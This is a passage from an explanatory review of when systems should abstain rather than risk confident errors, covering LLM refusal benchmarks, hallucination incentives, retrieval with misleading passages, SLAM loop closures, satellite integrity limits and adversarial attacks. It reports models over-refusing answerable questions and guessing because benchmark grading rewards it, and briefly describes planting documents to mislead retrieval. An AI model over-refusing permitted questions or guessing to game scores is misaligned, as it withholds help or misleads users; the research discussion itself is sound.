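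Training a model to abstain proved harder. The researchers trained Llama on 2,000 Musique questions, replacing the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient text with "I don't know". Llama then abstained on 38.8% of test questions, down from 53.6% before the training. When trained on the same questions with all the original answers, it abstained on 31.4%. The "I don't know" examples helped, but the 1,600 examples with answers probably taught it to answer more often.

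### Refusing for the right reason

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models on a wider range of defects. They began with 100 questions that every leading model in the study could answer from a single passage. They then used language models to alter each question or passage in one of 176 ways, for example by deleting a fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. A model should still answer after slight alterations, which left the answer recoverable, but should refuse after stronger ones. This gave 1,600 test cases, and the researchers made another 1,506 from questions that come with several documents.

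A refusal counted as correct only if the model also chose the correct reason from a list. On single passages, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, with 73.0% of refusals correct. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%.

The models withheld bad answers more often than these figures suggest, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as a failure. Refusals often cited missing information when the actual problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. The reason still matters, because a missing leave policy calls for another search, while two contradictory policies require someone to decide which is in force.

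Refusals alone are a poor measure of a model's reliability. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-passage cases that called for a refusal, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across the models, those that missed fewer refusals generally refused more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78). Many of the differences between models therefore resemble the effect of moving a refusal threshold, and don't show that one model is much better than another at recognizing which questions to refuse.

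The effect of model size on refusal was mixed, contrary to the abstract's claim that larger models do no better. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across sizes of OLMo. Only the Qwen models stayed below 17% at every size. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 extra tokens for reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

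Training on pairs of better and worse responses helped more, improving OLMo's refusal accuracy at every model size, by a factor of up to 3.4. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the leading ones. Current models may do considerably better, particularly if developers trained them on this kind of task.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames hallucination on the way researchers grade models. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper first explains that some uncertainty is unavoidable. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a general pattern, so it needs to have seen the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training, even if the text contains no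 errors.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so always guessing gives the highest expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading.

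They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the test states in its instructions. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t, so a model gains by answering only if its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. The rule is Chow's, expressed in exam points. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.

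Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each answers 60 questions correctly and with certainty. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

With no penalty, B ranks above A even though 30 of B's answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the standard benchmarks to adopt penalties, because a few special tests for false answers won't change much if developers still compete on tests that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer, because a model can then answer more often when the threshold is low and abstain more often when it is high. It can't make that adjustment reliably if the penalty is hidden.

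A chatbot that can search still has an incentive to guess. If a search for the Irish policy returns only booking instructions, and the chatbot gets credit only for right answers, it will score better on average by guessing a number of weeks than by saying it doesn't know.

The argument that scoring rewards guessing is sound, but it is less clear how much of models' behaviour it explains. The evidence is a set of mathematical proofs and a survey of benchmarks. A direct test would train two copies of the same model under different grading rules and compare how often they guess. Incentives to guess can't explain why GPT-4o refused most of the answerable questions in RefusalBench. Developers evidently also train for other things, and some of that training makes models too cautious.

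The penalty also works only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models for their confidence, the models gave the highest possible rating to more than 73% of responses, yet accuracy was between 40% and 69%. A model like this would answer nearly every question at any threshold. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm an error does. At the same threshold, their scheme would deduct as many points for a wrong number of weeks' leave as for a wrong drug dose.

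Even a well-calibrated model could be confidently wrong when a retrieved document is misleading. If the documents it retrieves are nearly always right, high confidence is reasonable for an answer that one of them clearly supports.

### The same questions with missing and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested missing and misleading evidence on the same questions. His benchmark, GRAB-RAG, has 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions, which consists mostly of simple factual questions, and half from HotpotQA. Each question comes with five passages in one of four conditions:

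- **Supportive:** all five passages come from those that the test set pairs with the answer. Each question has only one or two such passages, so they repeat.
- **Degraded:** three of the five are such passages, and the other two are on a related topic but lack the answer.
- **Missing:** all five are on a related topic and none contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack the answer.

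A model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two. Setiawan's software created misleading passages by replacing the right answer with a wrong one of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the biography unchanged. The software could make a suitable change for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

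Setiawan tested three small models: Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. He ran each of them with five policies for deciding when to abstain:

- **No instruction:** the prompt tells the model to answer using only the passages.
- **Explicit instruction:** the prompt also tells it to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** the model first reasons about whether the passages are sufficient.
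- **Memory comparison:** the model answers once from the passages and once without them. If it is at least 50% confident in the answer from memory, and the two answers differ, the system abstains.
- **Contradiction check:** the model again answers from memory. If that answer is confident, a separate model looks for any passage that contradicts it, and the system abstains if it finds one.

The table averages the results over the three models and two sets of questions. The "correct answers lost" columns cover only the questions that a model answered correctly from supportive passages under the explicit instruction, and show how many of these it declined under each policy. The explicit instruction scores zero with supportive passages by definition.

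| Policy | Answered when misled | Answered with supportive passages | Correct answers lost, supportive | Correct answers lost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Explicit instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Memory comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

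With the explicit instruction, no model answered more than 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, according to the paper's detailed results, though its introduction gives a looser limit of 3%. When the evidence was misleading, the models answered 41.6% of questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error, 3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in other ways.

The prompt explains much of this. It told the models to use only the passages and to abstain if those lacked enough information. A passage naming Anne Archer as the singer does contain enough information, so a model that named her was following its instructions. Her name is still a confident error, and the person asking would have no warning of it, but the error shows that the instruction was wrong for the task, not that the models ignored it. Reasoning step by step about whether the passages were sufficient helped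 little for the same reason.

Under the explicit instruction, the models answered about 63% of misleading cases from Natural Questions but only 20% from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one name in a HotpotQA passage often breaks its connection with the other facts the question needs. The model may then detect that the facts don't fit together without identifying which one is false. If so, a misleading passage is most dangerous when it fully answers a simple question.

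### Checking documents against the model's memory

Both of Setiawan's cross-checks greatly reduced the number of answers based on misleading text, but they also discarded many correct answers. The models' memories were a poor standard of comparison, since the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly without documents. When a model was confident in a wrong answer from memory, the check could reject a correct passage.

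Suppose a search returns misleading text for 50 of 1,000 questions, and the model would answer 500 of the others correctly. At the rates Setiawan reports, the memory comparison prevents about 14 answers based on misleading text and discards about 249 correct ones, or roughly 18 for each answer prevented. The contradiction check prevents about the same number and discards about 155 correct answers. These estimates exclude the ordinary wrong answers that the checks would also stop, so the trade-off is somewhat better than they suggest. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend deploying either.

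The checks can also miss misleading text. If the model has no confident answer from memory, any answer the passages support will pass. Phi had no answer from memory for 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the memory comparison made almost no difference. Phi answered 13.0% of misleading cases with the comparison and 13.6% under the explicit instruction. If the model's memory contains the same error as the passage, the two agree and the error passes the check.

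Larger models might do better, since they store more facts and could detect more false ones. Their stored facts would also contradict fewer correct documents, so the checks would do less harm. But storing more facts doesn't help if a model gives more weight to the document. Setiawan cites Xie and colleagues (2024), who found that leading models readily accept coherent, convincing text that contradicts what they learned in training. He did not test models of that size.

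The test differs from ordinary use in other ways. All the questions were in English and had short answers, and Setiawan ran compressed versions of the models that fit on a home computer. He judged 26 of 200 edited passages to be obviously broken, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Without these, the models answered slightly more often when misled, so the broken passages didn't create the effect. The lack of any passage with the right answer may matter more, because real searches often return true and false passages together.

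Model size may make little difference for a company's private documents, because no model can remember a leave policy that was not in its training data. If the model abstains or has low confidence when it answers from memory, the check accepts the document, whether current or old. If the model instead remembers Ireland's legal minimum and mistakes it for the company's policy, the check may reject the correct document because the company offers more leave than the minimum.

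### Confidence and further searches

A system can also estimate confidence from how the model produced its answer. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) describes a system that answers from five passages, estimates its confidence and searches for more passages if the estimate is too low. It stops when the estimate is high enough or it has used up a fixed number of searches.

A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and Kamthan's main measure of confidence is the average probability of the tokens in an answer. For commercial models that don't reveal these probabilities, the system asks the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. On one set of factual questions, the threshold removed low-confidence answers, none of which matched the expected answer exactly. Of the high-confidence answers that remained, 57.6% matched, and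 some of the rest were probably correct but worded differently.

Kamthan's other measures worked less well. He expected a good answer to agree closely with the retrieved evidence, but this measure proved unsuitable for short answers. It would also favour a planted error, which agrees perfectly with the passage that contains it. Repeating the question has a similar weakness. If every attempt uses the same outdated leave policy, the model may answer "18 weeks" each time, and the system will count the agreement as confidence.

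Searching further can help when the first passages lack the answer, but better retrieval doesn't by itself stop a model from guessing. When Baidya (2026, *PassiveQA*) improved how a system split documents and ranked passages, and made the model review its own answers, the rate of false answers rose from 42.7% to 51.7%. Baidya argues that better retrieval finds more convincing passages even when they lack the answer, which makes the model more likely to respond anyway.

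### Comparing sources

Checking whether a passage is misleading requires evidence from outside it, such as another document. Setiawan suggests comparing the retrieved passages or running a second, independent search, but leaves this to future work. He cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found conflicting information in about 25% of the sets of passages returned by web search. A system that abstained whenever it detected a conflict would therefore stop answering up to a quarter of questions.

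Baidya measures disagreement among retrieved passages with a conflict score, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between their vectors. But two copies of a parental leave policy that differ only in the number of weeks allowed, 18 or 26, would have almost identical vectors and a conflict score near zero. Two passages on different aspects of parental leave could get a much higher score without disagreeing. It would be better to extract an answer from each passage separately and compare the answers.

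As with face matches, agreement counts only if the sources are independent. A company usually has just one official leave policy, so a second source may not exist. It is more practical to record who is responsible for each policy, which subsidiary it covers and when it expires. The search can then exclude expired policies. This would have excluded the undated copy if someone had entered its expiry date.

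### Asking the user

Sometimes the missing fact isn't in any document because it concerns the person asking. Baidya gives the example of someone who asks a legal chatbot whether she is entitled to redundancy pay. The chatbot finds the correct rule, which requires two years' service, and reports it accurately, but wrongly tells her that she is entitled to the pay. She has worked for her employer for only 14 months.

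Baidya's system can therefore answer, ask or abstain. It should ask when the user could supply the missing information, and abstain when no reply could help. For the parental leave question, it should first ask which subsidiary the user works for. If she answers "Ireland" and the collection has no Irish policy, it should abstain.

Baidya trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to choose among the three responses. Before training, the best of his systems abstained on fewer than 14% of the questions where it should have. The trained model abstained on 58.1% of them, and its rate of false answers was 33.8%, compared with 42.7% for the basic retrieval system. Joren and colleagues got a worse result by adding "I don't know" to the training answers, perhaps because Baidya's examples also included the reasoning behind each choice. But his model still often answered when it should have abstained,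 and its rate of false answers is far too high for legal advice.

### Refusing unless a lookup succeeds

All these methods let the language model produce an answer, then try to judge whether to trust it. Wu (2026) calls this statistical abstention in *Never the Number* and proposes an alternative, structural abstention, in which a system can answer only questions its designers defined in advance. The system doesn't need to estimate its confidence, because it has no way to answer anything else.

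Wu led the development of such a system at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Sales staff used it to ask about figures in a company database, and it worked in four steps:

1. A language model interprets the request and asks for missing details. If someone types "sales", it asks which product, place and kind of store she means.
2. Ordinary software compares the details with a list of a few thousand question templates. If none fits, the system suggests similar questions that it can answer.
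3. The system shows the user the complete question, such as "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?", and waits for her to confirm it.
4. Ordinary software turns the confirmed question into a database query and runs it. The same question always produces the same query.

The language model can affect which question the system answers but not the figure it returns. The model may also write the sentence around the figure, but for the guarantee to hold, ordinary software should insert the figure, because a model writing the whole sentence could change it.

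The software can also refuse questions that make no sense for the data. If a store belongs to two categories, for example, adding the categories' sales together would count that store's sales twice. A language model writing its own query might return the inflated total, and a user who can't read database queries would have no reason to doubt it. Wu also cites the Spider 2.0 benchmark, on which a leading model of the time completed 21.3% of tasks using real industrial databases, compared with 91.2% on an earlier benchmark with simpler databases.

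Structural abstention prevents invented figures, but a figure can still be wrong. A designer may have linked a template to the wrong column, or a user may confirm a question without reading it properly. The database may also be out of date. If the company's table of leave entitlements still lists an old figure of 18 weeks for Ireland, the lookup will return that figure. The design therefore handles missing evidence better than misleading evidence, although one table is easier to keep correct than thousands of documents.

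The design's main drawback is that it answers fewer questions. Wu recommends it only when users can't check the answers themselves, when they keep asking the same kinds of question, and when a wrong answer is worse than a refusal. His disclosure rules exclude all performance figures, so the case study reports that people used the system for about two years but omits the refusal rate, which would largely determine whether the design is practical.

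Parental leave suits this approach because a template needs only the subsidiary, the type of leave and the length of service. An employee's question about combining her leave with a sabbatical probably won't match any template. Wu suggests passing such questions to a language model that answers from documents and can abstain when its confidence is low. The chatbot should then tell the employee whether her answer came from the lookup or the model, because only the lookup rules out an invented number.

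## Why robust estimation treats a wrong measurement as worse than a missing one

A system that combines many measurements into one estimate can leave out a doubtful one and still give an answer. Suppose a robot takes ten readings of the distance to a wall 20 m away, each with a standard error of 1 m, and averages them. The average has a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32 m, which rises to 1/√9, or 0.33 m, if one reading is missing. But if one reading is 70 m, perhaps because the laser pulse went through an open door, the average moves by 50/10, or 5 m.

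Small errors don't have this effect. If one of n readings has an extra error of b metres, the expected squared error of the average is 1/n + b²/n², compared with 1/(n − 1) if the robot leaves that reading out. Leaving it out is better only when

b > √(n/(n − 1))

For ten readings the limit is 1.05 m, so a reading that is off by half a metre is still worth keeping. But a wrong reading can do more harm than a missing one because it can move the average by any amount, while a missing reading only takes away the information it would have added.

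The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of measurements that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to move the estimate arbitrarily far. One bad reading can move the mean that far, so its breakdown point is 1/n, or 10% for the ten readings here. Their median is halfway between the fifth and sixth in order of size. It stays within the range of the good readings until five are bad, so its breakdown point is 50%. Replacing one reading with 70 m moves the median by about 0.14 m on average, and 700 m would move it no further.

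When all ten readings are good, the median is less precise than the mean. Its standard error is about 0.37 m, roughly that of a mean of seven readings. Robust methods lose a little precision on good data but protect against rare, very large errors.

### How a false loop closure bends a map

A robot without satellite positioning has to build a map and work out where it is on that map at the same time, a problem called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). It estimates each movement from its wheels, cameras or lidar, which gives a chain of measurements called odometry. Each measurement has a small error, and the errors add up to drift. The robot can correct the drift when it recognises a place it has visited before. This is called a loop closure, and it links two points that are far apart in the chain but close together in space.

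The software then looks for the set of positions that best fits all the measurements. The usual method, least squares, divides each measurement's error by its standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The best set of positions is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose a robot drives 100 m down a corridor in steps of 1 m, each with a standard error of 0.1 m. At the end, its distance from the start has a standard error of 0.1 × √100, or 1 m. It then sees a door that looks just like the one where it set off, and the recognition software reports a loop closure with a standard error of 0.1 m. Least squares gives the closure 100 times the weight of the whole odometry chain, so it places the robot at

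100 × 0.1² / (0.1² + 1²) = 0.99 m

from the start. To make this fit, the software shrinks every step from 1 m to about 1 cm, and everything the robot mapped along the corridor moves too. On a route with turns, the map bends and folds instead of just shrinking.

If the robot fails to recognise a place it has returned to, the map keeps its drift, typically about 1 m after the same distance. The map is still usable for many purposes, and the robot can correct it the next time it passes that place.

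Place recognition systems rank earlier images by similarity to the current one and need a threshold to reject wrong matches. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022), a survey, explains that the most common metric for these systems is recall at 100% precision, because a single false match can make the whole mapping process fail. To calculate it, a tester raises the threshold until no false match remains and measures the share of true revisits still reported. If a test route has 100 revisits and 60 of the correct matches score higher than the best-scoring false match, recall is 60%.

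One unlucky image pair can therefore determine the result. If a false match has the highest score, precision never reaches 100% and the measure is undefined. According to the 2023 tutorial *Visual Place Recognition*, researchers then use recall at 99% or 95% precision instead. A perfect score on one route is also weak evidence about the next. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, 60 correct matches without a false one would be compatible with up to about 5% of matches being false.

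Engineers often choose the threshold for accepting a match by hand, using a test with known answers. *Quantile Transfer for Reliable Operating Point Selection in Visual Place Recognition* (2026) presents a method that sets the threshold automatically from a calibration run over a route with known matches. The method is designed to maximize recall at a chosen precision.

### Letting the optimiser discard loop closures

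A recognition system looks at one pair of images at a time, so it can't tell two identical corridors apart. The optimiser, the program that finds the best-fitting map, has the robot's whole history and can check whether a loop closure fits the rest. Sünderhauf and Protzel (2012), in *Switchable Constraints for Robust Pose Graph SLAM*, gave each closure a switch s between 0 and 1, which the optimiser sets along with the robot's positions. It minimises the sum of three terms:

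- for each odometry step, (error / standard error)²
- for each loop closure, s² × (error / standard error)²
- for each loop closure, (1 − s)² / ξ

A closure has its full weight when s is 1 and none when s is 0. The third term is the penalty for switching a closure off. *AEROS* (2021), which presents a later robust method, explains that without this penalty the optimiser would disable every loop closure, since doing so always removes some error. A smaller constant ξ makes the penalty larger, so a recognition system could give a small ξ to the closures it is surest of. Sünderhauf and Protzel found that results hardly changed for values of ξ between 0.3 and 1.5, and used 1 throughout.

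In the corridor example, keeping the false closure on adds 100²/(1 + 0.01), or about 9,900, to the total. Switching it off adds 1, so the optimiser discards the closure. A closure that is wrong by half a metre would add about 0.25 and stay on, but it would do little damage.

The researchers added up to 1,000 false closures to five standard datasets and ran 2,500 trials. All but two produced a correct map. In one failure the optimiser had switched off 749 of 750 false closures, and in the other 299 of 300. In each case, the one left on distorted the whole map, although small areas were still accurate. Adding the Huber cost function, an older technique that reduces the influence of large errors, fixed both cases.

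More recently, Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026), in *TACO*, compared several ways of doing this on four real two-dimensional datasets, with ten sets of random false closures at each level. A run succeeded if the average error in the robot's path was below 0.75 m. The last three columns show the hardest of the main tests, which had as many false closures as true ones.

| Method | Success, 10% false closures | Success, 50% false | Precision, 50% false | Time per new closure, 50% false |
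|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable constraints | 100% | 95% | 99.9% | 3.6 s |
| Dynamic covariance scaling | 100% | 92.5% | 99.7% | 3.5 s |
| Graduated non-convexity | 100% | 92.5% | 99.9% | 23 s |
| TACO | 100% | 90% | 99.8% | 0.05 s |
| Max-mixture | 70% | 2.5% | 97.8% | 2.3 s |
| RRR | 40% | 0% | 81.0% | 2.0 s |

Dynamic covariance scaling has the same effect as the switches but calculates each weight directly, so the optimiser has fewer variables to solve for. Graduated non-convexity first solves an easier version of the problem, then increasingly discounts measurements that fit poorly. It was also one of the two best methods in a similar test with random false closures in *Robust Filtering* (2025). RRR groups closures by time and checks whether the groups agree.

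TACO is for robots that need an updated map while moving. When a closure arrives, the software recalculates only the affected part of the map and accepts the closure if every measurement there still fits. After every ten acceptances, it uses switches to look for mistakes among them. This second step lowered recall from about 95% to about 90% but raised the success rate with 50% false closures from 67.5% to 90%. Olivastri and colleagues conclude that low precision is a greater risk than low recall, because a distorted map is worse than one with some drift.

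Their results generally support this, but some details are less certain. They write that a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the precision of switchable constraints lowered the success rate by 5 points. With 40 runs at each level, 5 points is two runs, and the success rate rose again at the next level. In the abstract, they also claim a success rate above 90% for TACO in two dimensions, but their results show 87.5% at two of the levels.

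Robust optimisers also reduce the asymmetry. If the optimiser reliably discards a false closure, it wastes only some computing time, and the recognition system can use a lower threshold to find more true revisits. However, the *Quantile Transfer* paper warns that too many false matches can overwhelm the optimiser.

### Separate limits for aircraft

Satellite navigation for aircraft has official limits for both kinds of failure. A receiver can give the pilot a wrong position without a warning, or it can stop giving one during an approach to land. The rules use four terms:

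- The **alert limit** is the largest position error that is safe for a particular operation.
- The **protection level** is the receiver's own upper bound on its current error. The receiver doesn't know the true error, so it calculates the bound from the positions of the satellites and the quality of their signals.
- **Integrity risk** is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the pilot gets no warning within a set time.
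- **Continuity risk** is the probability that a service which was working at the start of an operation stops unexpectedly during it.

The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit. Suppose the vertical alert limit is 35 m. If the protection level is 25 m, the aircraft can use the position. If it is 50 m, the receiver abstains by reporting that the service is unavailable, even though the true error may be only 2 m. If the protection level is 25 m but the true error is 40 m, the receiver makes a confident error and gives the pilot misleading information.

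Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, detects faulty satellites by checking whether their signals agree. With the wall, two readings of 20 m and 70 m show that something is wrong but not which reading to blame, and a third reading of 20 m settles it. A satellite receiver has four unknowns to solve for, three for its position and one for the error in its clock. The procedure is as follows:

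1. With four satellites, some position always fits the signals exactly, so the receiver can't check anything.
2. With five, the receiver can detect that the signals disagree. But it can't identify the faulty satellite, because the signals fit exactly whichever one it leaves out.
3. With six or more, it can leave out each satellite in turn. If the rest agree only when one particular satellite is missing, that satellite is probably faulty.
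4. The receiver excludes the satellite and recalculates its position and protection level. With fewer satellites the protection level usually rises, and if it exceeds the alert limit, the receiver abstains.

The protection level also has to allow for faults too small for this test to detect.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the numerical requirements. The table gives those for a Category I precision approach, in which the pilot can rely on guidance down to about 200 feet before having to see the runway. The figures are from the *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023) by EUSPA, the European Union's space agency. EGNOS is a European system that broadcasts corrections and warnings for GPS.

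| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 10 to 35 m |
| Time to alert | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Continuity risk | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
| Availability | 99% to 99.999% |

ICAO sets the continuity limit per 15 seconds and the integrity limit per approach. Coordinates' *Performance measurement of EGNOS integrity and continuity* gives the length of an approach as 150 seconds, or ten of those periods, so the continuity limit comes to about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. ICAO therefore allows an unexpected loss of service in one approach in 12,500, but misleading information in only one in 5 million, which is 400 times stricter. Regulators chose the integrity limit to match that of the older radio landing system, so the ratio isn't a measurement of how much more harmful misleading information is.

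In practice the difference is larger. EUSPA states that EGNOS meets the integrity requirement but not the continuity requirement. Its continuity risk per 15 seconds is below 10⁻⁴ in the core of the service area and below 5 × 10⁻⁴ over most European land, but above 10⁻³ in some regions. This means that up to one approach in 1,000 is interrupted in the core, up to one in 200 over most of the land, and more than one in 100 in the worst regions. ICAO's guidance still allows countries to publish EGNOS approaches if they take precautions, such as not letting a flight plan rely on satellite navigation alone. These figures come from issue 3.5 of the document, and Inside GNSS's *EGNOS Safety of Life Updates* reports that issue 3.6 has new performance maps.

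The case for the integrity figure has to rest mostly on analysis of how the system could fail, because nobody can confirm the figure just by watching the system work. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁷, an operator would need about 15 million independent approaches without a failure. At 150 seconds per approach, that is 71 years of continuous flying. Continuity is much easier to measure because losses are more frequent and everyone notices them.

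A receiver could meet any integrity limit by never giving a position, so there are also limits on interruptions. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report on satellite-guided approaches likewise has separate requirements for hazardously misleading information and false alerts.

### When there are few measurements

Leaving out one of ten readings barely matters because the other nine contain almost the same information. With only two readings, leaving one out raises the standard error from 0.71 m to 1 m, and a wrong reading is worth keeping unless it is off by more than 1.41 m. With only one, leaving it out means having no estimate. Similarly, a receiver with four satellites can't leave one out and still calculate a full position.

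The max-mixture method's results in the *TACO* tests show how discarding too many measurements can harm a map. With 10% false closures, the method matched the 99.9% precision of dynamic covariance scaling but succeeded in only 70% of runs instead of 100%. Olivastri and colleagues say it failed because it tended to reject true closures, which left too much drift in the map. This may not be the whole explanation, because they also report that its failed maps diverged far from the true route.

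Having few measurements also makes wrong ones harder to detect. If the corridor robot travels 10,000 steps without a closure, its odometry has a standard error of 10 m. A false closure wrong by 8 m then adds only 0.64 to the total, less than the penalty of 1 for switching it off. The optimiser therefore keeps it, which introduces an error of about 8 m. Olivastri and colleagues describe the same weakness in TACO's first step. Early in a run or on a long route without closures, the optimiser can spread the error of a false closure over so many odometry steps that each still looks normal.

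A map may have thousands of loop closures, but a car's detector may be the only source of information about a pedestrian. If the system rejects a correct detection of the pedestrian as doubtful, nothing else in it makes up for the loss. The preference for missing measurements over wrong ones therefore doesn't carry over from mapping to emergency braking.

### When measurements are missing for a reason

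The calculation with nine readings assumes that the missing one could have been any of the ten. Suppose instead the sensor has a range limit and returns nothing for any reading above 20 m. About five readings remain, all of them too short, and their average is about 19.2 m. Their spread is also artificially small, so the robot would calculate a standard error of about 0.27 m, lower than the 0.32 m it would have had with all ten. The estimate would appear more reliable even though it is three standard errors from the truth. Taking more readings would lower the standard error further, but the average would still be too short.

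Missing readings can therefore produce a confident error even when no single reading is badly wrong. Using the median does not prevent this, because it is also calculated from only the short readings.

Robust methods can create this problem because they discard the measurements that disagree most with the rest. If a robot has drifted a long way, a true loop closure disagrees strongly with its odometry and looks like a false one. The method is then most likely to discard the closures that would correct the most drift. *Meridian* (2026), which locates a robot by matching what it sees on the ground to aerial images, deals with this by widening the tolerance in proportion to the distance travelled. The paper reports that without this adjustment, the filter was too strict to allow for normal drift. A wider tolerance also lets through more false closures, so the designers need a realistic estimate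 of how fast the robot drifts.

The operator can at least record why each measurement is missing. A reading lost to a random communication fault is fairly harmless, but a reading that is missing because the wall was too far away is evidence about the distance.

### When wrong measurements agree

Robust methods rely on agreement between measurements, so they work best when the wrong measurements differ from one another. If six of the ten distance readings come from a van parked 12 m away, the median falls between the two longest of those six, at about 13 m. A method that keeps the largest consistent group would discard the four correct readings as errors.

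Random errors are much easier to handle. Olivastri and colleagues also tested three of their datasets with 90% false closures, and switchable constraints still succeeded in 87% of runs. An error rate of 90% is far above the median's breakdown point of 50%, but a breakdown point describes the worst possible errors. Closures between randomly chosen places contradict the odometry and one another, so even a few true closures can form the largest consistent group.

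In practice, false closures often agree with each other. A robot driving along a corridor that looks like an earlier one may mistake it for that one in 20 images in a row. Suppose the odometry has a standard error of 1 m and all 20 closures put the robot 4 m from its true position. One such closure alone would add about 16 to the total if left on and 1 if switched off, so the optimiser would discard it. Keeping all 20 on also adds about 16, because moving the map to satisfy one satisfies them all. Switching them all off adds 20, so the optimiser keeps them.

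Sünderhauf and Protzel included groups of 20 consistent false closures in their trials. The method coped with them on five datasets but failed on a sixth, from a car park with four decks. Only two driveways connected the decks in the data, so there was little evidence of the decks' relative positions. The optimiser did not switch off a group of false closures between decks, and it produced a badly distorted map, no better than the one from ordinary least squares.

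RAIM has a similar weakness if it assumes that only one satellite is faulty, because two faulty satellites may indicate the same wrong position. The ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *ARAIM milestone 2 report* describes work on an advanced version that would combine several satellite systems and support vertical guidance. Satellites from separately run systems are less likely to share a fault. Deliberate deception is even harder to handle. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) notes that current robust mapping methods work well for places that look alike but not for robots that send misleading data.

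More images might not have helped in the car park, since new images of one deck could have matched another deck just as well. Sünderhauf and Protzel suggest that the software may need knowledge about the building, for example that the decks are level and can't intersect. A height reading from a barometer could also have distinguished the decks.

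## Attacks that cause wrong answers and attacks that cause abstention

Most of the errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign or adding a document to a collection the system searches. The attacker may want the system to miss something, report something false or abstain. Several common measures of robustness count an abstention under attack as a success for the defender, which is wrong if the attacker wanted the system to abstain.

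### Robust error with and without rejection

The usual measure comes from research on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. The attacker starts with an image x, whose right label is y, and may change it into any image x′ within a distance ε. The distance might be the largest change in the brightness of any one pixel. The standard robust error is the share of images for which

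some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y

where f(x′) is the classifier's output. The unaltered image counts as one of the possible x′. An abstention is never the right label, so it counts as an error.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a second definition for classifiers that can abstain, which this literature calls rejecting an input. An image now counts as an error if

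f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) equal to neither y nor "abstain"

The classifier must still answer correctly on the unaltered image, but it may abstain on any altered one. The table applies both definitions to a 60 speed limit sign, assuming the attacker can make only two alterations.

| Unaltered sign | Slightly altered | Heavily altered | Standard robust error | Robust error with rejection |
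|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | No error | No error |
| 60 | Abstains | Abstains | Error | No error |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | Error | Error |
| Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Error | Error |

The classifier in the second row fails the first test and passes the second. The last row shows why the second definition has a condition about the unaltered image. Without it, a classifier could get a perfect score by abstaining on everything. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) deals with this by reporting both adversarial error and natural error, which is the error on unaltered images. A classifier that always abstains has an adversarial error of 0% and a natural error of 100%.

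Laidlaw and Feizi argue that abstaining under attack is acceptable in many applications. A medical program can request further tests, and a car can make a controlled stop or hand over to a person. Al Makdah and colleagues similarly do not penalise abstentions on altered inputs, because the classifier has avoided a wrong answer. Both groups assume that the attacker wanted a wrong answer.

### Charging for abstentions under attack

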